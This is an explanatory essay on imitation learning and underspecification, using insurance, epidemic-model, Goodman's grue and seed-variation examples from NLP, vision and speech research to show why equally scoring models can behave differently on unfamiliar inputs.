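# Imitating humans and the underspecification of behaviour in new situations

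## What does human data leave open?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of someone doing it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, contrast it with reinforcement learning, where the program receives a reward for what it does. An imitating program gets no reward, only the demonstrations. Engineers like the method because showing a task, such as gripping an object with a robot hand, is often much easier than writing a formula that rewards doing it well. They have used it for self-driving cars since the 1980s and later applied it to helicopter flight and video games.

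The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which treats copying as a prediction problem. For each recorded moment, the program receives what the person saw and predicts what the person did. The records come from people acting in an environment, but the program does not act at all while it learns, as *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) points out.

By far the largest application is the language model. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-word prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the expert is whoever wrote the text. Among all the models π that a given network can represent, training looks for the one that maximises

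Σ over texts, Σ over positions: log π(next token | everything before it in that text)

which means the one that gives the highest total log-probability to the words people really wrote. Every term in the sum belongs to a text that exists. Companies put their chatbots through further training by other methods, but this first stage is imitation of people.

### The claim and its vocabulary

Suppose an insurer has ten years of one adjuster's decisions on household damage, and trains a model to decide as she would. She is the *demonstrator* and the model is the *imitator*. For a language model, the demonstrators are all the people whose writing is in the training text. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the examples come from and how often each occurs. In this town, pipes burst most weeks, a kitchen catches fire every few months, and there are no floods because the town is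 on a hill. The insurer keeps a random tenth of the files out of training, and the model's accuracy on those files is its *held-out performance*. A flood claim would be *off-distribution* because the training distribution contains no floods.

Suppose that in these files every claim for sudden damage was reported within a week and every claim for a slow leak was reported later. The adjuster paid the claims for sudden damage and refused the others. "Pay if the damage was sudden" and "pay if the claimant reported it within a week" both fit the whole record, and they get the same score on the held-out files. But if a man comes home from two months abroad to find that a pipe burst the day after he left, he would be paid under the first rule and not under the second.

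A record of human behaviour fits many different functions, and those functions give different outputs on inputs the record does not cover. The record alone therefore does not determine what an imitator will do on those inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the word *underspecification* for cases where a training procedure can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. It compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 constrains x and y but does not determine either.

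The insurer could find out which rule the model has learned by writing fifty claims for sudden damage that was reported late. This is a *stress test*, an evaluation on inputs chosen to show how a model generalises beyond its training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. A tester can compare results across subgroups, shift the whole test set away from the training distribution in a known way, or change one thing about an input and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, uses another check, testing whether a predicted risk moves in the wrong direction as a single measurement goes up.

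If the files don't distinguish between the two rules, which one the learner adopts depends on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the data. A network that picks up on numbers more readily than on free text would tend to learn the rule about reporting dates. A *prior* is an inductive bias in the form of a probability for each hypothesis before the learner sees the data. If the learner starts with 0.8 on the date rule and 0.2 on the suddenness rule, those probabilities stay the same after training, because every file fits both rules equally well.

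Two training runs on the same data can also produce different models if they use different random seeds. The *random seed* is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the examples. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected figures from medical imaging, where changing the seed shifts a model's test score with a standard deviation of roughly 0.002 to 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. These differences in overall score are small, but they don't measure how much two such models disagree about an unusual patient.

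The remaining terms concern how people and models go beyond their examples. *Extrapolation* is prediction for inputs outside the range of the examples, such as predicting what the adjuster would do with a £2 million claim if she had never seen one above £40,000. *Iterated learning* is an experiment in which each learner learns from the previous learner's answers. A trainee studies a few of the adjuster's decisions and rules on some new claims, a second trainee studies only the first one's rulings, and so on, until their rulings drift towards whatever prior the trainees share. *Representational similarity* measures how similar two models' internal responses to the same inputs are. A researcher might give two models the same thousand claims and check whether claims that produce similar internal responses in one model also do so in the other.

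### Two epidemics with the same beginning

It is easy to rig an invented case about insurance. D'Amour and colleagues have a better one, which uses the textbook model of an epidemic. The model divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered. Two equations do most of the work:

dS/dt = −β · S · I/N

dI/dt = β · S · I/N − I/D

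Here β is the transmission rate, the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everybody were still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start nearly everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation simplifies to dI/dt = (β − 1/D) · I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine only this rate, so any pair of β and D that gives the same rate fits them.

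| | Long illness | Short illness |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Infectious period D, in days | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth β − 1/D, per day | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| R = βD | 3 | 1.4 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |

Cases double every three and a half days in both columns, but in a city of a million, one disease peaks at 300,000 people infected at once and the other at 45,000.

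The reason is that the early course of an epidemic depends on the difference between the transmission and recovery rates, while the long run depends on their quotient (Clum and Mixon, 2020, *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections*). That quotient is R, the number of people each case infects in a fully susceptible population. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R. By then a share (ln R)/R has recovered and everyone else is infected, so the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. *Exact solution of the Kermack and McKendrick SIR differential equations* (2020) also derives this formula. The long illness peaks when only a third of the city is still susceptible, and the short one when 71% is.

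D'Amour and colleagues ran this as a learning problem. They generated an epidemic from the equations, gave the learner only the early infections, and used gradient descent (a search that improves a guess in small steps) to estimate β and D. Different starting values of D led to widely varying forecasts. Two of the fits matched the observed days identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Changing the distribution of starting values also changed the spread of forecasts. So a setting that the program needs in order to run, but that has nothing to do with the disease, acts as a prior.

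The ambiguity also appears in work on real diseases. An appendix to *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) pairs infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days with matching transmission rates. All three pairs fit the same early growth, with R at 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023), Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne simulated noisy daily counts and measured how much a Bayesian analyst would learn from them. After five days of data, the true growth rate was over 25 times more probable than before. The transmission rate was the hardest of the tracked quantities to learn.

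The two curves differ very slightly from the first day, because each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person, so perfect counts could in principle tell them apart. Epidemiologists therefore distinguish structural identifiability (whether ideal data could determine the parameters) from practical identifiability (whether the available data do). The problem here is practical, and solving it takes a different kind of information. Later counts help, because infections decline after the peak at a rate that depends on D. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, found across several epidemic and growth models that estimates generally tighten as the observed period gets longer, and that measuring additional quantities, such as how many people are currently infectious, substantially improves estimates of recovery rates. Forecasters also use outside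 knowledge, such as measurements of virus in patients to inform D and surveys of who meets whom to inform β.

### Two other ways to fail

A model can also fail in new situations because it learned to rely on the wrong cue in its training data. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 130 skin lesions with and without purple ink from a surgical marker, and ran the pictures through a neural network that European regulators had approved for detecting melanoma. The network correctly cleared 84.1% of the harmless moles without ink, 45.8% with ink, and 97.2% when the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures. The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training images may have carried ink more often than harmless moles did. This is plausible, but it is an inference, since the experiment tested the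 finished network and not its training.

If the inference is right, a new random seed would not have helped. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the ink records a doctor's suspicion, which may rest on things the photograph doesn't show. A model that uses the ink will then beat one that ignores it on both the training and held-out images. Every training run therefore tends to learn the same defect, and adding more images of the same kind strengthens that tendency.

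When a problem is underspecified, the function the builder wants is among the top scorers, but so are others the builder doesn't want, and the score doesn't favour any of them. The seed, the starting point or some other detail then determines which one a run returns, so different runs can, but need not, return different functions. If D'Amour and colleagues had started every search from the same value of D, all their forecasts would have agreed, for reasons unrelated to the disease. Disagreement between runs that score equally well is therefore good evidence that the data left something open, but agreement may only mean that the runs share a bias.

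The other failure occurs when a model is too weak to represent its target, which statisticians call misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues mention imitators that receive only the present moment as input, while the demonstrator's choice depends on everything that went before. For example, an insurance adjuster remembers who has claimed three times this year, but the model receives one file at a time. Some of this error shows up on familiar inputs, because no function available to the model fits them properly. The error can also grow. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under misspecification, the standard training objective can produce a model that falls further behind the best available one as sequences get longer. An early mistake takes the imitator into situations where it imitates less well, as when a self-driving car drifts towards the edge of the road.

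A sufficiently expressive model removes this particular problem. Foster and colleagues show that if the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour and total reward stays within a fixed range, cloning with the logarithmic loss can come close to the demonstrator's performance, and the amount of data needed does not grow with the length of the task. But their guarantee only covers tasks that begin the way the recorded ones began, so it does not extend to the man with the burst pipe. Similarly, the learner in the epidemic example had exactly the right equations and still could not forecast the peak.

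### When the target is a person

The correct answer for an imitator in a new situation is what the demonstrator would do there, and nobody has recorded that. Other kinds of prediction can be checked more directly. A forecast of when an epidemic will peak can be checked after the peak has passed, and a biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous. Someone who tests an image classifier on blurred photographs can often write the answers in advance, because blurring a photograph doesn't change what it is a photograph of.

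Good sense can't replace knowledge of what the demonstrator would have done. Foster and colleagues define the demonstrator as an arbitrary policy, which need not be a good one. If the adjuster would have refused the traveller purely out of stubbornness, a model that pays him makes a better decision but imitates the adjuster less accurately. The insurer may well prefer the better decision, but then it wants something other than an imitator and needs some other source for what "better" means.

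When the data don't show what a person would do in a new situation, it is sometimes possible to ask her. In online imitation learning, the program acts, and the expert marks what she would have done in each situation it reaches. This works when the expert is available, though Foster and colleagues note that such access can be costly or infeasible. It is hard to see how it could work in full for the people who wrote a large body of web text, since many are anonymous and some are dead. Even a willing demonstrator can only answer about situations that come up or that someone thinks to describe, and what she expects to do may differ from what she actually does.

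With many demonstrators, the behaviour to imitate is less clearly defined. Two adjusters might agree on every file in the archive but disagree about the traveller. In that case, "what the adjusters would do" has two answers, and nothing in the archive shows that they disagree.

The adjuster is in a similar position to her imitator. She also learnt from a limited set of cases, and when her first flood claim arrives, she'll extrapolate from them with her own inductive bias. Whether the imitator extrapolates the same way depends on how closely its bias resembles hers, which held-out performance does not measure.

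## Why can more of the same data not settle it?

Suppose the insurer buys files from ninety other hill towns, where people also report every sudden loss within a week and every slow leak later. The archive is now many times larger, but the rule about suddenness and the rule about reporting dates both still fit every file.

The general argument is short. Let P be the training distribution, and let f and g be two functions that give the same output on every input to which P gives any weight. The expected loss of a function is the average penalty ℓ for the gap between its output and the demonstrator's answer y. Then

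E[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E[ℓ(g(x), y)], for x and y drawn from P

because both sides average the same numbers. A sample from P will, with probability 1, contain only inputs on which f and g agree, so they also get the same score on the sample, whatever its size. For a learner that assigns probabilities to hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(g | data) / Pr(f | data) = [Pr(g) / Pr(f)] × [Pr(data | g) / Pr(data | f)]

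and the last bracket equals 1, so the odds between the date rule and the suddenness rule stay where the prior put them.

If P gives late reports of sudden damage even a small weight p, the expected losses of f and g can differ, though by no more than p times the largest possible penalty. A big enough sample will then contain a claim on which they differ.

### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its classic form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman picks a future time t and calls a thing *grue* if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for the first emerald dug up after t. The second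 claim doesn't require any emerald to change colour, since the later ones could have been blue all along.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words you start with, so we can't dismiss grue as a trick word on that ground. The word *bleen* applies to things that are examined before t and are blue, and to things that are not examined before t and are green. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for them green would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

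Goodman took it for granted that we are right to expect the next emerald to be green, and asked what makes "green" a better word to predict with than "grue". His answer was that "green" is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in a great many past predictions. The riddle shows that "expect the pattern to continue" is an incomplete instruction, because any record contains many patterns, but it doesn't show that all of them deserve equal confidence. If Goodman's answer is right, a network trained to imitate people may not continue the patterns they would, because entrenchment depends on human linguistic habits, which the network need not share.

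### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems turn the worry into a statement about learning algorithms. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) considers *off-training-set error*, which is error on inputs that do not appear in the training set. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms A and B, A does better than B on as many target functions as B does better than A.

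Suppose there are five kinds of claim, the adjuster always pays or always refuses each kind, and the archive covers three of them. She might pay both of the remaining kinds, only the first, only the second, or neither. Whatever a learner predicts for these two kinds, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. Averaged over the four cases, it gets one of the two right, the same as random guessing would on average.

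The theorem applies even to methods that look obviously sensible, such as cross-validation. Engineers often use it to choose between algorithms, holding back part of the data and keeping the algorithm that predicts that part best. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the algorithm that predicts it worst. Over all possible targets, neither has the advantage. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, he argued that anyone who fits a function to data and relies on it elsewhere implicitly assumes something about the physical universe.

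That assumption may be a very good one. The theorem counts all targets equally, and when there are many kinds of claim, nearly all targets have no pattern. An adjuster picked at random from them would in effect toss a coin for each kind of claim, and nobody could learn to imitate her. But real adjusters treat similar claims similarly. Giving every target equal probability is itself a prior, and a strange one, because a learner that held it would learn nothing about unseen cases from any record.

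The result also depends on how errors are penalised. Wolpert notes that with squared error, some algorithms are better than others even without any assumptions about the world. For example, if the right answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, guessing ½ always gives a squared error of ¼, while guessing 0 or 1 gives ½ on average. This is a reason to hedge when nothing is known about the target, but it is no reason to expect the pattern in the data to continue.

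### A rule that switches at a new event

A more reasonable prior favours simple functions over complicated ones, which might eliminate rules like grue. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that shows to what extent it does.

Their imitator is an idealised Bayesian one. Its hypotheses are computer programs that predict the demonstrator's next action from everything that has happened so far. A program that is L bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. As the record grows, programs that predicted it well gain weight, and the imitator's own prediction is the weighted average of all of them. The construction then goes as follows:

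1. Take any program ν that models the demonstrator. It could be the correct one.
2. Choose an event E that has never happened in the record, such as the arrival of a flood claim.
3. Write a second program ν′, which makes the same predictions as ν until E has happened and from then on predicts something else. It might predict that the adjuster refuses every claim.
4. The second program consists of the first plus a test for E, a description of the new behaviour and a few lines to join them. If this adds Δ bits, the prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^−Δ times that of ν.
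5. As long as E has not happened, ν and ν′ have given the same probability to every decision in the record. The ratio of their weights is therefore what it was at the start.

With Δ = 20, the ratio is at least 1 in 1,048,576, whether the imitator has seen ten files or ten billion. Every program has such a twin, so at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight belongs to programs that switch to the new behaviour once E happens. Grue has the same structure, with the arrival of time t as the event.

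More data do raise Δ, because a longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Once a flood claim has come in, for example, ν and ν′ make different predictions, and the adjuster's next few decisions will distinguish between them. But Δ rises extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, slower, for example, than the logarithm of the logarithm of the record's length. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still keep meeting road conditions that have no precedent in them.

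A single rival with one chance in a million is not much of a concern if the imitator simply acts on its predictions. Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens when further training by reward amplifies such leftover probability. Twenty bits is also very little, less than three characters of ordinary text at eight bits each. The switch can be that short only if ν already contains the concepts it needs, though a good model of an insurance adjuster presumably does contain "flood" and "refuse". A program that had to define them from scratch would need far more bits and would have a negligible weight. ν also has a vast number of such rivals, one for each combination of event and new behaviour. The argument gives a minimum weight for each of them but no estimate of their total weight.

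The length of a program also depends on the programming language, a difficulty that goes back to Goodman. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" built in, "all emeralds are green" is a longer program than "all emeralds are grue". No amount of data without E can overcome a handicap that the language gives to ν or ν′, because such data does not bear on the choice between them. Theorists usually regard the dependence on language as harmless, because translating from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, which enough data will outweigh. This reasoning requires data that distinguishes the hypotheses.

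The idealised imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a scheme that no real computer can run in full. Cohen and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their negative results, but they argue that the scheme represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its problems are a reason to be wary of systems that come closer to it. That warning seems fair, but the results don't measure any existing network. A real network might give a particular ν′ far more or far less weight than one in a million.

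### Equal scores from ordinary training

In the construction above, somebody writes the rival program on purpose. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a case in which ordinary training produces the rivals without anyone's help. They used a simplified neural network called a random feature model, which computes

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

Here x is a list of d numbers, W is a table of random weights that stays fixed, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and θ is a second set of weights that the model learns. The target is just a linear function of x. If the model has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, many choices of θ fit the examples perfectly, and the procedure uses the one with the smallest overall size. Gradient descent finds the same θ if it starts at zero.

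The only arbitrary choice in the set-up is W, which the random seed determines. D'Amour and colleagues showed that, as the number of examples, the number of neurons and d all grow in fixed proportion, two models with independently drawn W have indistinguishable error on the training distribution. The functions they compute are still about as different as two functions with that error can be.

To expose the difference, the researchers chose a small vector to increase one model's error and added it to every test input. That model's error roughly tripled, but the error of an independently drawn model on the same shifted inputs hardly changed. Alongside the calculation, the researchers ran simulations with d = 80, averaged over 50 repetitions.

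This result holds even as the number of examples goes to infinity along with the size of the network, so it doesn't depend on a shortage of data in the usual sense. It does assume an adversary who knows W and picks the worst direction. Every such model has a vulnerable direction that depends on its seed, but the analysis doesn't show how often an ordinary change of circumstances would be in that direction.

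*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for language models, starting with a tiny artificial language. Two rules define its strings, such as aaabbb: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in the training data. The test loss is therefore the same however a model completes the prompt, whether or not it follows the first rule by adding two b's.

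They trained a small Transformer (the kind of network behind most current language models) on this language and tested it on eight-letter prompts that break the second rule. They also trained two versions with extra examples of such prompts, which ended with unequal numbers of a's and b's in one version and equal numbers in the other.

| Training | Loss on valid strings | Broken prompts completed with equal numbers | Range across runs |
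|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| With unequal examples added | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| With equal examples added | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses are close, though not identical, and the behaviour on broken prompts covers most of the possible range. The models in the second and third rows saw additional data, so they show only that a low loss is compatible with very different behaviour, not that ordinary training produces it. The first row is more informative about ordinary training. Its 20 runs differed only in their seeds, and the best followed the rule on broken prompts nearly twice as often as the worst. The untrained networks scored zero on this test, so they learned something about broken strings from valid ones, even though the loss did not require it.

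Natural text is messier than this, and hardly any string of words has a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues accept that if every string has some probability, only one distribution over strings achieves the lowest possible expected loss. But a model can come extremely close to that minimum and still behave differently on rare strings. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. In a simplified statistical model of text, they start from a distribution that has this ability and alter it only on prompts made of n worked examples and a question, by making the second most likely answer slightly more probable than the most likely one. The altered model gets these questions wrong. Its extra expected loss is at most about

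log 2 × cⁿ

where c is a number below 1 that limits how likely such prompts are. If c were one half, then for prompts of thirty examples the extra loss would be less than a billionth.

Real language models do learn in context, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to the inductive bias of training. This is plausible, but their proof relies on long prompts. Short prompts with two or three examples are presumably much more common in text, so ignoring the examples in them would raise a model's loss more. The loss may therefore explain more of the ability than they suggest.

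Even two models that give identical outputs on every input may behave differently after further training, because different sets of internal weights can produce the same outputs but respond differently to that training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Transformers with equal loss after their initial training differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning on a new task. This matters in practice because companies normally train their language models further.

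### When the data are enough

Data can still settle a good deal, most simply when it covers the new case. Suppose one claim in 2,000 is a late report of sudden damage. The chance that 6,000 files contain no such claim is (1 − 1/2000)^6000, or about 5%. A few of these claims are enough to separate the two rules, which even a million files without one could not do. Suppose the adjuster follows her rule, whichever it is, 95% of the time. If the learner starts with a probability of 0.2 for the suddenness rule and sees her pay one late claim for sudden damage, the odds shift by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the probability rises to 0.83. After a second such payment it is 0.99.

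For a model trained on a large part of the web, many situations that sound new will have close precedents in the text. A record can even be used to estimate how often its source will produce something new. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, divides the number of kinds of case that appear exactly once by the total number of cases. If 30 kinds of claim appear once each in an insurer's 10,000 files, about 0.3% of future claims should be of a kind that the archive lacks. This holds only while the source stays the same, so the estimate would not account for new flood claims if the insurer opened an office by a river.

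The data may also be enough if the class of possible functions is narrow. If the insurer knew for certain that the adjuster ignores reporting dates, it could rule out the date rule without more files. But a small class is not always sufficient. The epidemic model had only two unknown numbers, and the early case counts still fixed just one combination of them. The class must contain no two functions that agree on the training distribution but differ on the cases of interest. The knowledge needed to narrow the class in this way has to come from outside the record. If that knowledge is wrong, the class may not contain the demonstrator's real behaviour.

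The argument is also weaker when the rival functions are much more complex than the intended one and the learner prefers simple functions. A rule that needs 200 extra bits has a weight of about 10^−60 relative to the original, which is small enough to ignore. Most of the bizarre continuations one can invent are like this. But the rivals worth worrying about are mostly like the date rule, which is no more complicated than the suddenness rule.

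Goodman's riddle and the switching program show that functions can fit the same data equally well and still behave differently, but they don't show how likely training is to produce each one. That probability depends on the training procedure's inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems don't provide it either, because they average over all targets equally. The toy language does give some actual frequencies. Ordinary training carried the first rule over to broken prompts less than half the time on average, which is far more often than an untrained network does but far too rarely to rely on.

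## How differently do identically trained classifiers behave?

In the toy language, 20 runs that differed only in their seeds treated broken prompts quite differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found the same with ordinary English sentences. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 (fine-tuning means training a model further on one particular task). The copies began with the same BERT weights and saw the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

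The task was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One training example pairs "Finally she turned back to him" with "She turned to him", and the right answer is that the first implies the second. A person reaches that answer by understanding the sentences, but a much cruder rule gives the same result by answering "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. McCoy and colleagues call this rule the lexical overlap heuristic. It fails when the same words play different roles. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

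On held-out examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then ran a stress test called HANS, which includes sentence pairs where the word-matching rule gives the wrong answer. In the pairs below, the first sentence never implies the second, and guessing would score 50%.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
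|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

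People find the subject–object swaps in the top row easy. The worst copy accepted every one of them as a valid inference, while the best rejected 66.2%. Little of this gap comes from some copies rejecting inferences more often in general, because all the copies scored between 93% and 98% on sentences where the word-matching rule gives the right answer.

The copies seem to have relied on the shortcut to different degrees. Even the best were not far above chance, so it would be wrong to say that some had learned grammar and others had not. The test sentences are also very similar, so a small difference in a model's confidence may flip many answers at once. The copies behaved alike on the passive sentences in the bottom row, where a shared bias led nearly all of them to fail on nearly all the sentences.

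McCoy and colleagues think that training has many equally good stopping points, and that the initial weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. To reduce the variation, they suggest either models with stronger inductive biases or training data that covers more kinds of sentence. All their copies started from the same pretrained BERT weights, and they guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the copies vary more. D'Amour and colleagues later pretrained five larger BERTs from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times. The pretraining seed affected the HANS scores, and the 100 resulting models' rankings by held-out accuracy and by HANS score were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07).

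### Retrain, compare, stress-test

The same group turned this kind of experiment into a general protocol. They run an existing training procedure several times, varying something that should not matter, usually the random seed. They confirm that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out performance, then run all of them on a stress test suited to the application.

They check the spread on the stress test in three ways. It should be large compared with the spread in held-out scores, or with the differences between other kinds of model. It should be unpredictable from held-out scores, because if the models with slightly better held-out scores also did better on the stress test, the models were not equal to begin with. And the differences should be systematic, meaning larger or more regular than if each model's mistakes were random.

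For image recognition they used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common baseline network, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a bigger network already trained on a much larger set of pictures. One stress test, ImageNet-C, artificially damages the held-out photographs. The other, ObjectNet, has new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

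| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNets' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on undamaged photographs, and a copy's held-out score did not reliably predict its score on damaged images. But the copies' scores hardly differed on images with altered brightness, and differed only slightly on ObjectNet. For BiT, the held-out score also somewhat predicted the ObjectNet score, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

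Classifiers with similar accuracy can still disagree on many images. Two ResNets with nearly the same ObjectNet score gave different answers to 51% of the images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is expected, because both networks were usually wrong on ObjectNet and each image has many possible wrong answers. But even copies of BiT, which was right about half the time, disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images, compared with 9% of the comparable ImageNet ones.

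In a medical example, researchers trained ten networks in the same way to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' scores varied more on these pictures than on the standard test, and the smaller number of pictures (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. For two of the networks, the relationship between the predicted probability of disease and its actual frequency was almost identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

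The group also measured how far language models rely on gender stereotypes. They asked models to rate the similarity of sentences such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking", then repeated the comparison with "a man". A model that ignores stereotypes should show no gap between the two ratings. Across 100 fine-tuned BERTs, the correlation between this gap and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On the task they were trained for, the same models' ratings all correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a slightly narrower range, 0.31 to 0.55, between different types of model.

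### A speech recogniser in 2026

Those networks all date from 2020 or earlier and are small by current standards, but newer ones still have the problem, at least in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted Granite-Speech, a recogniser built around a language model with two billion parameters, by training it on 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six different seeds. The six word error rates (roughly, the percentage of words the model gets wrong) differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the same collection, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

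Every run began from identical weights, so the seed could change only the order of the recordings and which connections were randomly switched off during training (dropout). Most of the spread remained without dropout, which suggests that the order of the recordings caused it, though the researchers had not ruled out small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how evenly the recogniser treats different groups of speakers. On a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the group it recognised least accurately, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The researchers compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the system compresses the audio before it reaches the language model. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8%. For the gaps between age groups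 and between men and women, compression accounted for about 90%.

More varied training data helped. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 460 to 960 hours by adding a more difficult set of recordings, the seed mattered more than compression on only 6 of 30 measures, down from 23. When they went from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean speech, the spread between seeds grew. This fits the argument about more of the same data, but with six seeds it is weak evidence. A model four times as large also showed the pattern, with three seeds 0.06 points apart on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. All these results come from one family of English speech recognisers with most of the weights frozen.

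### How much of the spread is noise?

A test set is only a sample, so some networks will do well on it by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured this effect by training 60,000 copies of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The best and worst copies were 1.4 points apart on the test set. When he split the 10,000 test images into two halves, the copies in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

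He also derived a way to separate real differences from luck. Suppose n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of copies that get image i wrong. If a mistake on one image were unrelated to mistakes on any other, the variance of the test score would be (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). Whatever variance is left over comes from some copies being truly better than others:

real variance ≈ variance of the test score − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

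In this case the standard deviation of the test score was 0.149 points, and chance alone would give 0.145. That leaves √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, for real differences between the copies. For practical purposes the copies were equally good, and keeping the best-scoring one would have gained nothing.

The result changes when the test images come from a different source than the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and found a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. So noise explains most of the variation on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data. The ObjectNet figure is close to the 0.2 points that D'Amour and colleagues observed. These differences are still small. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, it takes about 50 runs on average to get one pair that differs by more than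 a point. The large differences in this field come from tests that isolate a single shortcut, damage the images badly or switch to a very different source of data.

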